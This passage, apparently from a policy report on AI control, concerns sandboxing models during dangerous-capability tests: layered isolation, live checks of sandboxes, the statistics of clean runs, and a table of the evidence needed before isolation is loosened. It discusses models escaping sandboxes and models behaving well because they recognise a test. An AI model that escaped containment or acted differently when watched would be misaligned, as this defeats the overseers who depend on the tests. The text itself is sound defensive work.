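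The narrower claim has better support, and it is a good reason not to rely on a standard virtual machine alone. It does not prove that several stronger barriers would also fail. Even if dangerous models were freely available elsewhere, a developer could prevent its own tests from adding to the damage.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes putting the sandbox inside an outer boundary enforced by separate controls. The monitors and records sit between the two, where the model cannot easily alter them. Testers can then relax controls inside the sandbox, or ask the model to try to escape from it, while the outer boundary protects everyone else. If each barrier independently had a 5% chance of failing, both would fail 0.25% of the time. In practice the advantage is smaller, because the same flaw or the same careless administrator may affect both.

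It is also difficult to tell whether a sandbox works. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, Whiteley (2026) considers this the real problem. *Sandman*'s developers checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access. All six could reach the internet because the software that created them had never installed the block, and only a live check revealed this.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem that will require investment. They also think an additional dollar is better spent on control than on alignment. Their view is more persuasive because they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

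If sandboxing may not be enough for the most capable models, a developer has more reason to start with its strictest isolation. It should be willing to postpone a test when even that isolation looks inadequate.

### What evidence should permit a step-down

Before it loosens the default isolation, a developer needs evidence about both the model and the sandbox. A model that stays contained may be too weak to escape, or it may be capable but tightly confined. The developer can't tell from a low capability score whether the sandbox is connected to the internet, or from a successful check of the sandbox what the next model could do to it.

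METR's draft rules out a dangerous ability by using tasks that any model with the ability should be able to do. The developer must show that its model robustly cannot do them, even after a serious effort to improve its performance with fine-tuning, good prompts and the best available tools. The developer can sometimes also argue from a comparison with a previously assessed model. For hacking, the model should get a large token budget, and its results should stop improving well before the budget runs out.

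Testers need to check the isolation from inside the test environment. Siddik recommends that they define the scope of the test, list every tool, credential and outbound connection, and try those connections before the run. Siddik also recommends keeping network records and deciding in advance who can pause the test and whom to notify. A developer that can't list what a model can reach has no basis for judging which further access would be safe.

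A record of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it may seem. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026), a study of a hacking agent, reports that none of its 20 main runs contacted a decoy system that the agent was supposed to leave alone, but it does not treat this result as a guarantee. It also excluded a pilot run that it had failed to measure, instead of counting it as another success.

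Even if the runs were independent, 20 runs without an incident would be compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 23,500, testers would need about 70,000 clean runs. Few developers can collect that many before a decision, so they should rely more on the isolation than on their record of clean runs.

The evidence should also match the access that the developer wants to add. These conditions would be reasonable for an agent with hacking tools and reduced safeguards:

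| Step-down | Evidence that should permit it | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a store of approved software | Live checks find no onward connection, and the model fails to get past the store in long, supervised attempts | A diagram or label describing the store as isolated |
| Opening a few outside connections | Monitoring reliably blocks deliberate test violations before they take effect, and experts have confirmed that the tasks are solvable | The model's statement that it would stay within its scope |
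| Using the model on internal systems | Long and varied work in an isolated copy of those systems produces no serious unauthorised actions | A short review, or good behaviour that the model may have shown because it recognised a test |
| Returning to ordinary isolation | Thorough testing rules out the ability to defeat that isolation, with a margin for better tools | A low score on a quick benchmark |

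Someone outside the team that wants the access should review this evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators working inside a company could examine whether agents could escape its sandboxes and whether anyone would notice. It acknowledges that developers may hesitate to reveal their sandbox configurations and access controls, since an attacker could use this information. A developer could let evaluators inspect these on its premises without taking copies. If it won't allow that, it should at least have a reviewer on its own staff who can refuse the step-down.

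The developer should write down the conditions for relaxing isolation before testing begins, as the scientists at Asilomar did for some of their experiments. Otherwise, a team under pressure to release a model can decide that whatever results it has are good enough. The approval should cover only the checkpoint, tools and connections that the team tested. It should lapse if any of these changes substantially or if someone discovers a flaw in the barrier. The model should then return to the stricter level until the team has repeated the relevant tests.
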